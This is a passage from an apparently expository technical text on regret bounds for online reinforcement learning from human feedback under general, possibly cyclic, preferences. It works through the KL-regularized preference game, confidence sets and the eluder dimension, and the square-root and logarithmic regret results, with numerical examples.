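# Regret bounds for online reinforcement learning from human feedback with general preferences

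## Setting up the problem: comparisons, the preference game and regret

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on comparisons. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training shifts the model towards the kind of response that wins. In online RLHF, the comparisons are collected during training. The current model writes the responses, so every update changes which responses are compared next. A regret bound is a theorem that caps the total amount by which the models from T rounds of this process fall short of the best one.

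In most of the theory, each response has a hidden reward, people tend to pick the response with the higher reward, and the best response is the one with the highest. General preferences are modeled without a reward, so people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no response at the top. Measuring a shortfall from the best then requires a new definition of "best", which game theory provides.

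### One round of training

The theory treats a language model as a policy $\pi$ that assigns a probability $\pi(a|x)$ to each possible response $a$ to a prompt $x$. A real model writes token by token, and $\pi(a|x)$ is the product of the token probabilities, but the theory treats the whole response as a single action. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a situation, takes one action, and gets feedback only on that action. Training starts from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{ref}$, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

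Round $t$ then goes like this:

1. A prompt $x_t$ arrives from a fixed distribution.
2. The learner picks two policies and samples one response from each: $a_t$ from its main policy $\pi_t$, and $b_t$ from a second policy.
3. An annotator returns one bit, $y_t = 1$ for $a_t$ or $y_t = 0$ for $b_t$. The bit is random, and the probability of a 1 is $P^*(x_t, a_t, b_t)$.
4. The learner adds the comparison to its data and computes the next pair of policies.

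As Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, the learner controls both policies, so this is self-play and not a contest with a real adversary. The second policy makes the comparison possible and, ideally, informative. The regret defined below ignores the second policy because only the main policy is meant to be deployed.

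Nobody updates a large model after every comparison. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) lets the learner collect a large batch of comparisons between updates, and its experiments used only three updates. That small number is worth remembering when a theorem lets T go to infinity.

### Preferences with and without scores

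Everything now depends on the function $P^*$ behind the annotator's bit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, each response has a reward $R^*(x,a)$, and

$$P^*(x,a,b) = \sigma\big(R^*(x,a) - R^*(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, $P^*$ is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards, so the log-odds $\log\frac{P^*}{1-P^*}$ equal that difference. The general preference model, which includes Bradley-Terry as a special case, assumes only that $P^*(x,a,b) + P^*(x,b,a) = 1$, so any response ties with itself.

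Here is a preference function that the general model allows and Bradley-Terry does not. Take one prompt with three possible responses, where A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.8, and C beats A with probability 0.8. Rewards that fit would need

$$R(A)-R(B) \;=\; R(B)-R(C) \;=\; R(C)-R(A) \;=\; \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.386.$$

The three differences on the left add up to zero for any rewards, but the three log-odds add up to 4.16, so no rewards fit, even approximately.

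One can still fit a Bradley-Terry model to such data, but the result depends on which pairs the data contain. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives the three responses equal rewards and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, the model fits those pairs perfectly but predicts that A beats C 94% of the time, when the true rate is 20%. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that the reward model that training converges to depends on the policy that generated the comparisons, while an ideal model of pairwise preferences does not. This matters a good deal in online learning, where that policy keeps changing.

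Munos and colleagues treat it as an open question whether individuals have cyclic preferences, but observe that a population can have them even if no member does. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. If the three preferences in the cycle are equally strong, no mixture of consistent annotators can produce a probability above 2/3, because a single ranking can agree with at most two of the three. The running example uses 0.8, which exceeds this limit, because it keeps the arithmetic simple, but preferences that strong are probably not realistic.

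Ye and colleagues note that Bradley-Terry reward models in practice predict about 70% of human choices, and take this as a sign that the model fits badly. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because noise in human choices limits the accuracy of any predictor. In the cycle above, even a perfect predictor would be right only 80% of the time. Their direct comparison is better evidence. With the same base model (LLaMA3-8B) and the same data, a pairwise preference model scored 94.8 on the reasoning part of the RewardBench test and a Bradley-Terry reward model scored 87.8, with little difference on the chat and safety parts. This is a decent reason to use pairwise models, but it is little evidence of cycles, since a model that reads both responses side by side could be better at judging a proof for reasons unrelated to cycles.

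Even if cycles are rare, it still makes sense to use the general model in a regret bound, because a theorem that assumes less applies to more kinds of preferences. The question is how much weaker the bound becomes as a result.

### From the von Neumann winner to the preference game

The replacement for "highest-scoring" comes from dueling bandits, which Yue and colleagues formalized in 2009 with search engines in mind. A learner has K actions, picks two each round, and sees which one wins. Early work mostly looked for a Condorcet winner, an action that beats every other action, but the three-response cycle has no such action.

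In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) proposed randomizing according to a von Neumann winner, a probability distribution over actions that wins at least half the time against every action. One always exists because the comparisons define a symmetric zero-sum game. Von Neumann's minimax theorem gives any such game an optimal mixed strategy, and by symmetry that strategy guarantees at least a draw. In the cycle, the von Neumann winner plays A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. Any action the opponent picks beats one of the three, loses to another and ties with itself.

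Voting theory has other substitutes for the Condorcet winner, but Dudík and colleagues give a good reason to avoid them. The Borda winner is the action with the best average record against a uniformly random action. In the cycle, all three responses tie at 0.5. Adding an exact copy of B, which A beats, raises A's average to 0.575 and lowers C's to 0.425, making A the Borda winner. The von Neumann winner splits B's one-third probability between the two copies. This robustness seems worth having for language models, whose response space is full of near-duplicates.

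The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes the first algorithm by Dudík and colleagues for the contextual version of the problem, in which two independent copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm play against each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces this line of work to Wang and colleagues, who in 2023 reduced the learning problem to finding equilibria in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and then to the groups of Munos and Ye. Those two groups added a penalty for leaving the reference policy, which makes the problem resemble actual RLHF.

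The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{ref}(a)}$, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. (From here on the prompt $x$ is left out of the formulas; every quantity is an average over prompts.) Write $P^*(\pi,\pi')$ for the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. The preference game has two players, one choosing $\pi$ to maximize and the other choosing $\pi'$ to minimize

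$$J(\pi,\pi') = P^*(\pi,\pi') - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref}) + \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{ref}).$$

A small $\eta$ means a heavy regularization penalty. As $\eta$ grows, the penalty shrinks and the game approaches that of Dudík and colleagues. The penalty is usually added because the learned preference model tends to be accurate only on responses like those it was trained on.

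Ye and colleagues attribute the choice of raw win probability as the payoff mostly to history. If the payoff were log-odds, then under a Bradley-Terry model the game would split into two separate problems of maximizing reward minus penalty, which is ordinary RLHF. The game doesn't split this way when the payoff is win probability, so even when rewards exist, its equilibrium is in general a different policy from the one that reward-based RLHF aims at. Regret bounds for the two settings are therefore relative to different target policies.

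The game has exactly one equilibrium. The KL terms make $J$ strictly concave in $\pi$ and strictly convex in $\pi'$, so there cannot be more than one, and Munos and colleagues also prove that one exists. Both players use the same policy in this equilibrium. Ye and colleagues show this using the identity $J(\pi,\pi') + J(\pi',\pi) = 1$, which implies that swapping the players' policies in an equilibrium also gives an equilibrium. Since there is only one, the two policies must be equal. Setting $\pi = \pi'$ in the same identity shows that the value of the game is 1/2. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this equilibrium with the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 for players who respond to incentives imperfectly.

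There is a formula for it, or nearly. Fix the opponent's policy $\pi'$ and let $P^*(a,\pi')$ be the chance that response $a$ beats a draw from $\pi'$. The first player maximizes $\sum_a \pi(a)P^*(a,\pi') - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref})$ over probability distributions. Setting the derivative in each $\pi(a)$ equal to a common constant gives

$$P^*(a,\pi') - \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{ref}(a)} = \text{constant}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(a) \propto \pi_{ref}(a)\,e^{\eta P^*(a,\pi')}.$$

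The best reply takes the reference policy and reweights each response by an exponential of how well it does. At the equilibrium the opponent plays the same policy, which leaves the fixed-point equation

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{ref}(a)\,e^{\eta P^*(a,\pi^*)}.$$

The unknown policy $\pi^*$ appears on both sides of this equation, so we have to solve the equation to find it. Even before solving it, we can see that $\pi^*$ gives positive probability to exactly the responses that $\pi_{ref}$ can produce. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves the same for multi-turn conversations.

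In the cycle with a uniform reference policy, the solution is again 1/3 each for every $\eta$, because every response then wins half the time. If $\pi_{ref}$ instead answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the equilibrium at $\eta = 1$ barely differs from $\pi_{ref}$, with about 79% A, 8% B and 12% C. At $\eta = 10$ it is about 47% A, 12% B and 41% C. C gains the most because it beats A, the answer the reference policy gives most often.

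### The gap and the regret

How good is a policy that isn't the equilibrium? Let it face the opponent that hurts it most:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) = \frac12 - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi,\pi').$$

The equilibrium has gap zero and every other policy has a positive gap. The minimum looks forbidding, as it ranges over all policies, but the best-reply formula solves it. The strongest opponent plays $\pi'(b) \propto \pi_{ref}(b)\,e^{-\eta P^*(\pi,b)}$, where $P^*(\pi,b)$ is the chance that $\pi$ beats response $b$. Substituting this back turns the minimum into the logarithm of the normalizing sum:

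$$\min_{\pi'} J(\pi,\pi') = -\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref}) - \frac1\eta\log\sum_b \pi_{ref}(b)\,e^{-\eta P^*(\pi,b)}.$$

Try it on the policy "always answer A" in the cycle, with uniform $\pi_{ref}$ and $\eta = 10$. (Strictly, this policy is a limit of admissible ones, because it gives B and C no probability at all; its penalty is finite all the same.) The KL divergence is $\log 3 \approx 1.099$, which costs 0.110. Always-A beats A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, so the sum is

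$$\tfrac13\left(e^{-5} + e^{-8} + e^{-2}\right) \approx 0.0475,$$

with logarithm −3.048. The value against the strongest opponent is $-0.110 + 0.305 = 0.195$, and the gap is $0.5 - 0.195 = 0.305$. That opponent answers C about 95% of the time and wins 78% of its comparisons. Nearly all of the gap (0.284) is lost comparisons. The remaining 0.021 is the extra penalty that always-A pays for being even further from uniform than its opponent is.

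At $\eta = 1$ the same policy has a gap of 1.13, most of which comes from the penalty. So a gap is not a probability and can exceed 1/2. Gaps at different values of $\eta$ come from different games.

The regret adds up the gaps of the main policies:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t).$$

Each term of the regret involves the strongest opponent to $\pi_t$, which is usually a policy the learner never plays, so a learner can win most of its recorded comparisons and still have large regret. Dudík and colleagues used a different sum, which counted the learner's loss from both actions of every duel, measured against a single policy fixed over all rounds. Another version omits the penalties. Because theorems may bound different regrets, it helps to check which one each theorem uses before comparing them.

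Differences in notation can also mislead, though less seriously. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided duality gap, $\max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1,\pi) - \min_{\pi_2} J(\pi,\pi_2)$. By the swap identity, the first term equals $1 - \min_{\pi_2} J(\pi,\pi_2)$, so the two-sided gap is twice the gap above. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures shortfall as 1/2 minus the regularized value and uses yet another letter for the penalty.

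| Work | Reference policy | Weight on the KL penalty | Measure of shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | $\pi_0$ | $1/\eta$ | gap |
| Ye and colleagues | $\pi_0$ | $1/\eta$ | gap |
| Nan and colleagues | $\pi_{ref}$ | $\beta$ | twice the gap |
| *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* | $\tilde\pi$ | $\lambda$ | 1/2 minus the regularized value |
| Munos and colleagues | $\mu$ | $\tau$ | KL divergence from the equilibrium |

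A bigger difference is that T in the last row counts computing steps, while T in a regret bound counts rounds of feedback. Munos and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches the equilibrium at a rate of order 1/T in a game whose payoffs are already known. In a regret bound the payoffs are unknown, and the theorems usually assume that the equilibrium of any given preference model can be computed, without counting the steps this takes.

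### Fitting a preference model, and reading a rate

The learner has to estimate $P^*$ from bits. The standard assumption is that it starts with a list of N candidate preference functions, each satisfying $P(x,a,b) + P(x,b,a) = 1$. Maximum-likelihood fitting picks the candidate that makes the observed answers most probable, that is, the one with the largest

$$\sum_i \Big[\, y_i\log P(x_i,a_i,b_i) + (1-y_i)\log P(x_i,b_i,a_i)\,\Big].$$

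Suppose A has won eight of ten comparisons with B. The log-likelihood of these results is −5.00 for a candidate that gives A a 0.8 chance of winning, −6.93 for one that gives it 0.5, and −13.3 for one that gives it 0.2. The first candidate fits best, but the results are only about seven times as likely under it as under the second. Greedy sampling plays the equilibrium of the best-fitting candidate without allowing for this uncertainty.

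Realizability is the assumption that the true $P^*$ is on the list. Without it, more data may not help. Suppose the list holds only Bradley-Terry models, the truth is the cycle, and all three pairs appear equally often. The fit converges to the model in which everything ties, and the equilibrium of that game is $\pi_{ref}$. With the 80-10-10 reference policy and $\eta = 10$, $\pi_{ref}$ has a gap of about 0.049, which the learner incurs every round, however much data it collects.

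Assuming a finite list is not very restrictive, because the bounds depend on N through its logarithm and standard covering arguments replace an infinite family with a finite grid of representatives. Realizability is the more demanding assumption.

Since the bits are random, an unlucky run can mislead any learner. The theorems therefore hold "with probability at least $1-\delta$", meaning that the bound fails with probability at most $\delta$, which the reader may choose. The bounds typically depend on $\log(1/\delta)$, which only triples, from 4.6 to 13.8, when $\delta$ goes from one in a hundred to one in a million.

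Finally, the rate. A regret of order $\sqrt T$, written $O(\sqrt T)$, is at most some constant times $\sqrt T$ once T is large enough. The constant doesn't depend on T, but it may depend on everything else. The variant $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors too. With all constants set to 1, a million rounds look like this:

| Order of the regret | Total after 1,000,000 rounds | Average gap per round | Effect of another million rounds |
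|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 1,000,000 | 1 | doubles |
| $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 | 0.001 | grows by 41% |
| $\log T$ | 13.8 | 0.000014 | grows by 0.7 in total |

Regret of order $T$ means that the average gap per round does not shrink to zero. For example, always-A accumulates regret of 305,000 in a million rounds. At the $\sqrt T$ and logarithmic rates, the average gap does go to zero, but at very different speeds. Some policy in the run is at least as good as the average, so an average gap of 0.01 guarantees a policy with a gap of 0.01 or less. Reaching that average takes 10,000 rounds at the $\sqrt T$ rate and about 650 at the logarithmic rate.

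All of this assumed constants of 1, and the constants can swamp the rate. An example from the reward-based setting, where regret sums the shortfall in reward minus penalty and no opponent appears, is the bound that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for an algorithm named VPO:

$$\tilde O\Big(e^{\,2r_{max} + \eta\, r_{max}}\sqrt{\kappa d T}\Big).$$

Here $r_{max}$ is the maximum reward, and $\kappa$ and $d$ are other problem constants. The bound grows as $\sqrt T$. With $r_{max} = 1$ and $\eta = 10$, the exponential is about 163,000. Even if $\kappa d$ is 1 and the hidden factors are ignored, the bound after a million rounds still allows an average loss of 163 per round, although rewards are at most 1. That average falls to 1 after about 26 billion rounds.

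## A square-root bound: exploring with confidence sets

Ye and colleagues were the first to analyze the KL-regularized preference game for a learner that must discover $P^*$ by asking for comparisons. Their 2024 result implies regret of order $\sqrt T$, which later work improved. Their algorithm uses one of the two responses in every comparison for explicit exploration, and the cycle shows why that might be necessary.

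In the cycle with a uniform reference policy and $\eta = 10$, suppose the learner has compared A with B and B with C many times, but never A with C. The true cycle and the Bradley-Terry model from the previous section then fit the data equally well, and more comparisons of the same two pairs won't distinguish them. They differ on A against C, where the Bradley-Terry model gives A a 94% chance of winning instead of 20%. If the learner chooses the Bradley-Terry model, its equilibrium policy chooses A about 94% of the time, B 5% and C 1%. The true gap of that policy is 0.251, because an opponent who answers C wins most of the comparisons.

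### The main agent and the enhancer

The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Fit a preference model $\hat P_t$ by maximum likelihood to all comparisons so far.
2. Let the main agent play $\pi_t$, the equilibrium of the game with $\hat P_t$ as the payoff.
3. Let a second policy, the enhancer, play the $\pi'_t$ that maximizes the uncertainty about comparisons with $\pi_t$.
4. Collect $m$ comparisons between responses from $\pi_t$ and $\pi'_t$.

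After the last round, a validation set decides which of the main agent's policies to keep. The main agent is greedy, so all the exploration comes from step 3. There, the uncertainty about a pair of policies is

$$\Gamma_t(\pi,\pi') = \sup_P \frac{|P(\pi,\pi') - \hat P_t(\pi,\pi')|}{\sqrt{\lambda + \sum_{s<t}\mathbb E_s\big[(P-\hat P_t)^2\big]}},$$

where $P$ ranges over the N candidates and $\mathbb E_s$ averages over the comparisons that the round-$s$ policies generate. (The algorithm estimates these averages from the data.) The numerator is how far a candidate disagrees with the fit about the new pair of policies. The denominator is how far it disagrees about comparisons the learner has already made, plus a small constant $\lambda$ that keeps the ratio finite. A candidate produces a large ratio only if it matches the fit on the old data and departs from it on the new pair.

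This ratio is a soft version of a confidence set, the set of candidates that the data have not ruled out:

$$\mathcal C_t = \Big\{P : \sum_{s<t}\big(P(x_s,a_s,b_s) - \hat P_t(x_s,a_s,b_s)\big)^2 \le \beta^2\Big\}, \qquad \beta^2 = 2\log(NT/\delta).$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true $P^*$ is in this set in every round. The limit $\beta^2$ barely grows with the amount of data. For a million candidates, a million comparisons and $\delta = 0.01$, it is about 64, so the root-mean-square difference between the fit and the truth over those comparisons is at most 0.008. Ye and colleagues use such a set in their algorithm for a fixed dataset. Their online algorithm instead discounts each candidate by its disagreement with the fit, without a sharp cutoff.

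In the example, the two candidates disagree only about A against C. The enhancer should always answer C because the main agent answers A 94% of the time, which makes the expected disagreement $0.94 \times 0.74 \approx 0.70$. Answering B would not help tell the candidates apart. C then wins about 80% of its comparisons with A, and each win is 13.6 times as likely under the cycle as under the Bradley-Terry candidate, so a handful of comparisons is usually enough to identify the correct one.

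Bandit algorithms traditionally explore through optimism. *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) describes a learner that takes the action with the highest reward that any function in its confidence set allows. Either the action's reward is that high, or the learner finds that it is lower and the set shrinks. The policy that explores is therefore also the one whose regret is measured. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) divides these roles between two policies for reward-based RLHF, and uses the same names for them. The regret doesn't include the enhancer's shortfall, so the enhancer can explore freely.

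The enhancer might explore wildly. For any fixed candidate, the disagreement is largest when the enhancer gives a single response to each prompt, and nothing in the objective keeps that response sensible, so it could well be a long string of nonsense. Ye and colleagues therefore also give a version that restricts the enhancer to policies whose KL divergence from $\pi_t$, divided by $\eta$, is small relative to the uncertainty they offer. They prove that the true strongest opponent to $\pi_t$ satisfies this restriction with high probability, so the restricted enhancer can still make the comparison that matters for the gap.

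### How long the surprises can last

The enhancer finds the largest remaining disagreement, but the regret depends on how many rounds such disagreements can continue. The eluder dimension measures this. Russo and Van Roy named it after a politician who tries to elude reporters while telling them something new each time, and asked how long she can go on before they have pinned down her position. Wu and colleagues define it for preference models as follows. The uncertainty of a single comparison is

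$$U_t(x,a,b) = \sup_{P_1,P_2}\frac{|P_1(x,a,b) - P_2(x,a,b)|}{\sqrt{\lambda + \sum_{s<t}\big(P_1(x_s,a_s,b_s) - P_2(x_s,a_s,b_s)\big)^2}},$$

and the eluder dimension is the largest total that any sequence of T comparisons can produce:

$$d(\lambda,T) = \sup_{\text{sequences}}\;\sum_{t=1}^T \min\big\{1,\;U_t(x_t,a_t,b_t)^2\big\}.$$

Ye and colleagues use an "eluder coefficient", which replaces $U_t$ with $\Gamma_t$. Standard concentration and averaging arguments relate the two, up to constants and logarithmic terms.

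For a linear model, we can work out the sum. Let

$$P_\theta(x,a,b) = \tfrac12 + \langle\theta,\phi(x,a,b)\rangle,$$

where $\phi$ is a list of $k$ features that has length at most 1 and changes sign when $a$ and $b$ swap places. Assume that the coefficient vectors $\theta$ of any two candidates are at most 1 apart. Write $\phi_t$ for the features of the round-$t$ comparison and $V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t}\phi_s\phi_s^\top$. If $\Delta$ is the difference between two coefficient vectors, then $\lambda \ge \lambda\|\Delta\|^2$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

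$$U_t^2 \;\le\; \sup_\Delta \frac{\langle\Delta,\phi_t\rangle^2}{\Delta^\top V_t\,\Delta} \;=\; \phi_t^\top V_t^{-1}\phi_t.$$

Adding $\phi_t\phi_t^\top$ to $V_t$ multiplies its determinant by exactly $1+\phi_t^\top V_t^{-1}\phi_t$. Since $\min(1,z)\le 2\log(1+z)$, the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\min\{1,U_t^2\} \;\le\; 2\log\frac{\det V_{T+1}}{\lambda^k} \;\le\; 2k\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{k\lambda}\Big).$$

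The last step holds because $V_{T+1}$ has $k$ eigenvalues that add up to at most $k\lambda + T$, and their product is largest when they are equal. This is the elliptical potential lemma, and *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) has a similar short proof. With ten features and $\lambda = 1$, the bound is 230 after a million comparisons, and a second million adds only 14.

The logarithm is easier to see in the cycle. Suppose each of its three pairs has its own feature, so $k=3$. After the learner has compared a pair $n$ times, that pair's squared uncertainty is at most $1/(\lambda+n)$. Summed over comparisons, these bounds grow logarithmically, as $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ does.

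Other classes are less forgiving:

- **Quadratic models.** If the model is quadratic in $p$ features, the bound in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) grows like $p^2\log T$.
- **Logistic models.** Passing a linear score through a logistic curve multiplies Russo and Van Roy's bound by $r^2$, where $r$ is the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its shallowest. For reward differences up to 4, $r$ is about 14 and $r^2$ about 200. A lower bound in *Eluder dimension* (2026) also involves a ratio of slopes, so better algebra probably won't remove the problem entirely.
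- **Neural networks.** *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) shows that even a single ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks, can give a class whose eluder dimension is exponentially larger than the number of features it uses.

The eluder dimension can also be much larger than $\log N$. Suppose that under candidate $i$, response $i$ beats every other response with probability 0.8 and all other pairs tie. With a thousand such candidates, $\log N$ is only 6.9. But a learner that rules out candidate 17 learns almost nothing about candidate 18, so it may have to try nearly all the responses, and for small $\lambda$ the eluder dimension is close to a thousand. This example is adapted from Russo and Van Roy.

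### The theorem, and the regret it implies

Ye and colleagues state their theorem for large batches. Write $K$ for the number of rounds, since T here counts single comparisons. Given a target accuracy $\varepsilon$, set $\lambda = \varepsilon^2/9$ and

$$K = \min\{n : n \ge 2\,d(\lambda,n)\}, \qquad m = \frac{18K\log(2KN/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Under realizability, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at least one of the $K$ main policies has a gap of at most $\varepsilon$.

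The squared uncertainties, each capped at 1, add up to at most $d$ over the $K$ rounds, so by averaging, some round has a squared uncertainty of at most $d/K \le 1/2$. The batch size is just large enough for this bound to give a gap of $\varepsilon$.

For a million candidates from the ten-feature linear model, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the linear bound on $d$ gives $K = 422$ rounds of 19 million comparisons each, or about 8 billion in total. This many comparisons are enough, but nobody has shown that the algorithm needs so many.

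Wu and colleagues correctly remark that this result implies $O(\sqrt T)$ regret, but showing this requires the proof as well as the statement. The statement guarantees only one good policy somewhere in the run. A learner could use $n$ comparisons to find it and then play it from then on, with a gap of order $1/\sqrt n$ in each remaining round. The total regret, roughly $n + T/\sqrt n$, is smallest when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Getting $\sqrt T$ requires a bound on the gap in every round, which the proof contains.

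Take one comparison per round. Let $\hat J_t$ be the regularized payoff with $\hat P_t$ in place of $P^*$, and let $\pi^\dagger$ be the strongest opponent to $\pi_t$ in the true game. Because $\pi_t$ is the equilibrium of the fitted game, no opponent can push its fitted value below 1/2. Therefore

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t) = \tfrac12 - J(\pi_t,\pi^\dagger) \;\le\; \hat J_t(\pi_t,\pi^\dagger) - J(\pi_t,\pi^\dagger) \;=\; \hat P_t(\pi_t,\pi^\dagger) - P^*(\pi_t,\pi^\dagger).$$

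The KL penalties are the same in both payoffs and cancel. What remains is the error of the fitted model on one particular matchup.

The learner doesn't know $\pi^\dagger$ and may never play it, which is where the enhancer comes in. Since $P^*$ is in the confidence set, the error is at most $B\,\Gamma_t(\pi_t,\pi^\dagger)$ with $B = \sqrt{\lambda+\beta^2}$, up to a constant factor for replacing sample averages with expectations. The enhancer maximized $\Gamma_t(\pi_t,\cdot)$ over all policies, including $\pi^\dagger$, so

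$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t) \le B\,\Gamma_t(\pi_t,\pi^\dagger) \le B\,\Gamma_t(\pi_t,\pi'_t).$$

In other words, the learner is at least as uncertain about the comparison it makes as about the one that determines its gap. Now add up the rounds. No gap here exceeds 1, because a difference between two probabilities bounds it, so we can cap each uncertainty at 1 and apply Cauchy-Schwarz:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) \le B\sum_{t=1}^T \min\{1,\Gamma_t\} \le B\sqrt{T\sum_{t=1}^T\min\{1,\Gamma_t^2\}} = O\Big(\sqrt{d\,T\log(NT/\delta)}\Big).$$

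This takes $\lambda$ to be of order $\log(NT/\delta)$, which makes $B$ of order $\sqrt{\log(NT/\delta)}$. Xiong and colleagues do the same summation for linear rewards and also get $\sqrt T$. For a linear preference model, replacing the infinite family with a finite grid makes $\log N$ roughly $k\log T$, so the regret is about $k\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors.

This approach needs on the order of $d\log N/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reach an average gap of $\varepsilon$. The batched theorem requires about $d$ times as many comparisons but only about $2d$ model updates. The printed proof writes the value of the game as 0 instead of 1/2 and has a wrong sign in one confidence bound, but neither error affects the result.

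The bound doesn't contain $\eta$, so weakening the regularization doesn't change it. Nan and colleagues point out that this is an advantage over some of the later, faster bounds.

### Why the argument stops at $\sqrt T$

In this proof, the gap is at most the prediction error itself, and prediction errors shrink slowly. After $n$ comparisons of two evenly matched responses, the standard error of the estimated win rate is $0.5/\sqrt n$, which is 0.05 after a hundred comparisons and 0.005 after ten thousand. If the error in round $t$ is about $1/\sqrt t$, the total is

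$$\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{1}{\sqrt t}\approx 2\sqrt T.$$

A better confidence set could improve the constant, but as long as the gap is proportional to the error, the rate stays the same.

The first inequality in the proof does throw something away, however. The fitted value of $\pi_t$ against $\pi^\dagger$ is usually well above 1/2, because $\pi^\dagger$ pays a penalty for its distance from the fitted equilibrium. Keeping that penalty gives an exact identity:

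$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t) = \hat P_t(\pi_t,\pi^\dagger) - P^*(\pi_t,\pi^\dagger) - \frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\dagger\|\pi_t).$$

In the example with the wrong Bradley-Terry candidate, the prediction error is 0.645 and the KL term is 0.394, which leaves the gap of 0.251. Ye and colleagues keep the KL term through most of their proof but don't use it in their theorem. The logarithmic bound in the next section comes from using the regularization to replace the error with its square.

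### What the algorithm costs to run

Each round poses two hard computational problems. The main agent needs the equilibrium of a minimax game, which Ye and colleagues assume an oracle supplies. The enhancer has to search over policies and candidate models at the same time. Trying every combination is feasible with a short list of candidate models and a few responses, but a language model has far too many possible responses, and its preference model is a neural network with no convenient formula for $\Gamma_t$.

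*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), also by Russo and Van Roy, notes that choosing an optimistic action is NP-hard even when rewards are linear, if the actions form a polytope. The paper's alternative is to draw one plausible model at random and act as if it were true, which requires only a linear program. The split between main agent and enhancer also helps, by confining the uncertainty calculation to the enhancer.

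For their experiments, Ye and colleagues replaced both steps. They approximated the equilibrium with a self-play training loss. For the enhancer, they sampled four responses from the main policy and kept the winner of a tournament among them. When a learned reward ranks the responses, this keeps the KL divergence from the main policy below $\log 4 - \frac34 \approx 0.64$. But the tournament picks the response that looks best, while the theorem requires the one whose comparison is most uncertain, and these can easily be different responses.

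The resulting model won 17.7% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges a model's responses against its own. The same kind of training on a fixed dataset reached 9.4%. This is good evidence for collecting fresh comparisons during training, but not much evidence about the enhancer, because the experiment had no online version without one.

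## A logarithmic bound: greedy sampling proved step by step

If the gap were at most the square of the prediction error, an error of about $1/\sqrt t$ in round $t$ would add at most about $1/t$ to the regret, for a total of about $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that this holds under KL regularization, which gave the first logarithmic regret bound for general preferences. Their algorithm uses neither an enhancer nor an uncertainty bonus. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) later gave a shorter proof for the same algorithm, with much smaller constants.

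### The algorithm

Greedy sampling starts with $\pi_1 = \pi_{ref}$ and repeats four lines:

1. Receive a prompt, sample $a_t$ from the main policy $\pi_t$, and sample $b_t$ from $\pi_{ref}$.
2. Ask the annotator which response is better.
3. Find $\hat P_{t+1}$, the candidate that makes all the answers so far most probable.
4. Let $\pi_{t+1}$ be the equilibrium of the game with $\hat P_{t+1}$ as the payoff.

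The main policy is greedy, as in the square-root algorithm, but the second response now comes from a fixed policy that ignores the learner's uncertainty.

In an ordinary bandit problem, a greedy learner can get stuck. A bad early result makes a good action look poor, so the learner stops taking it and never corrects the mistake. Here the KL penalty prevents $\pi_t$ from dropping any response that $\pi_{ref}$ produces. The second response also helps because it always comes from $\pi_{ref}$, so the learner keeps comparing its current policy with the full range of reference responses. Greedy sampling therefore still explores, since half of all responses come from $\pi_{ref}$, although the regret doesn't count them.

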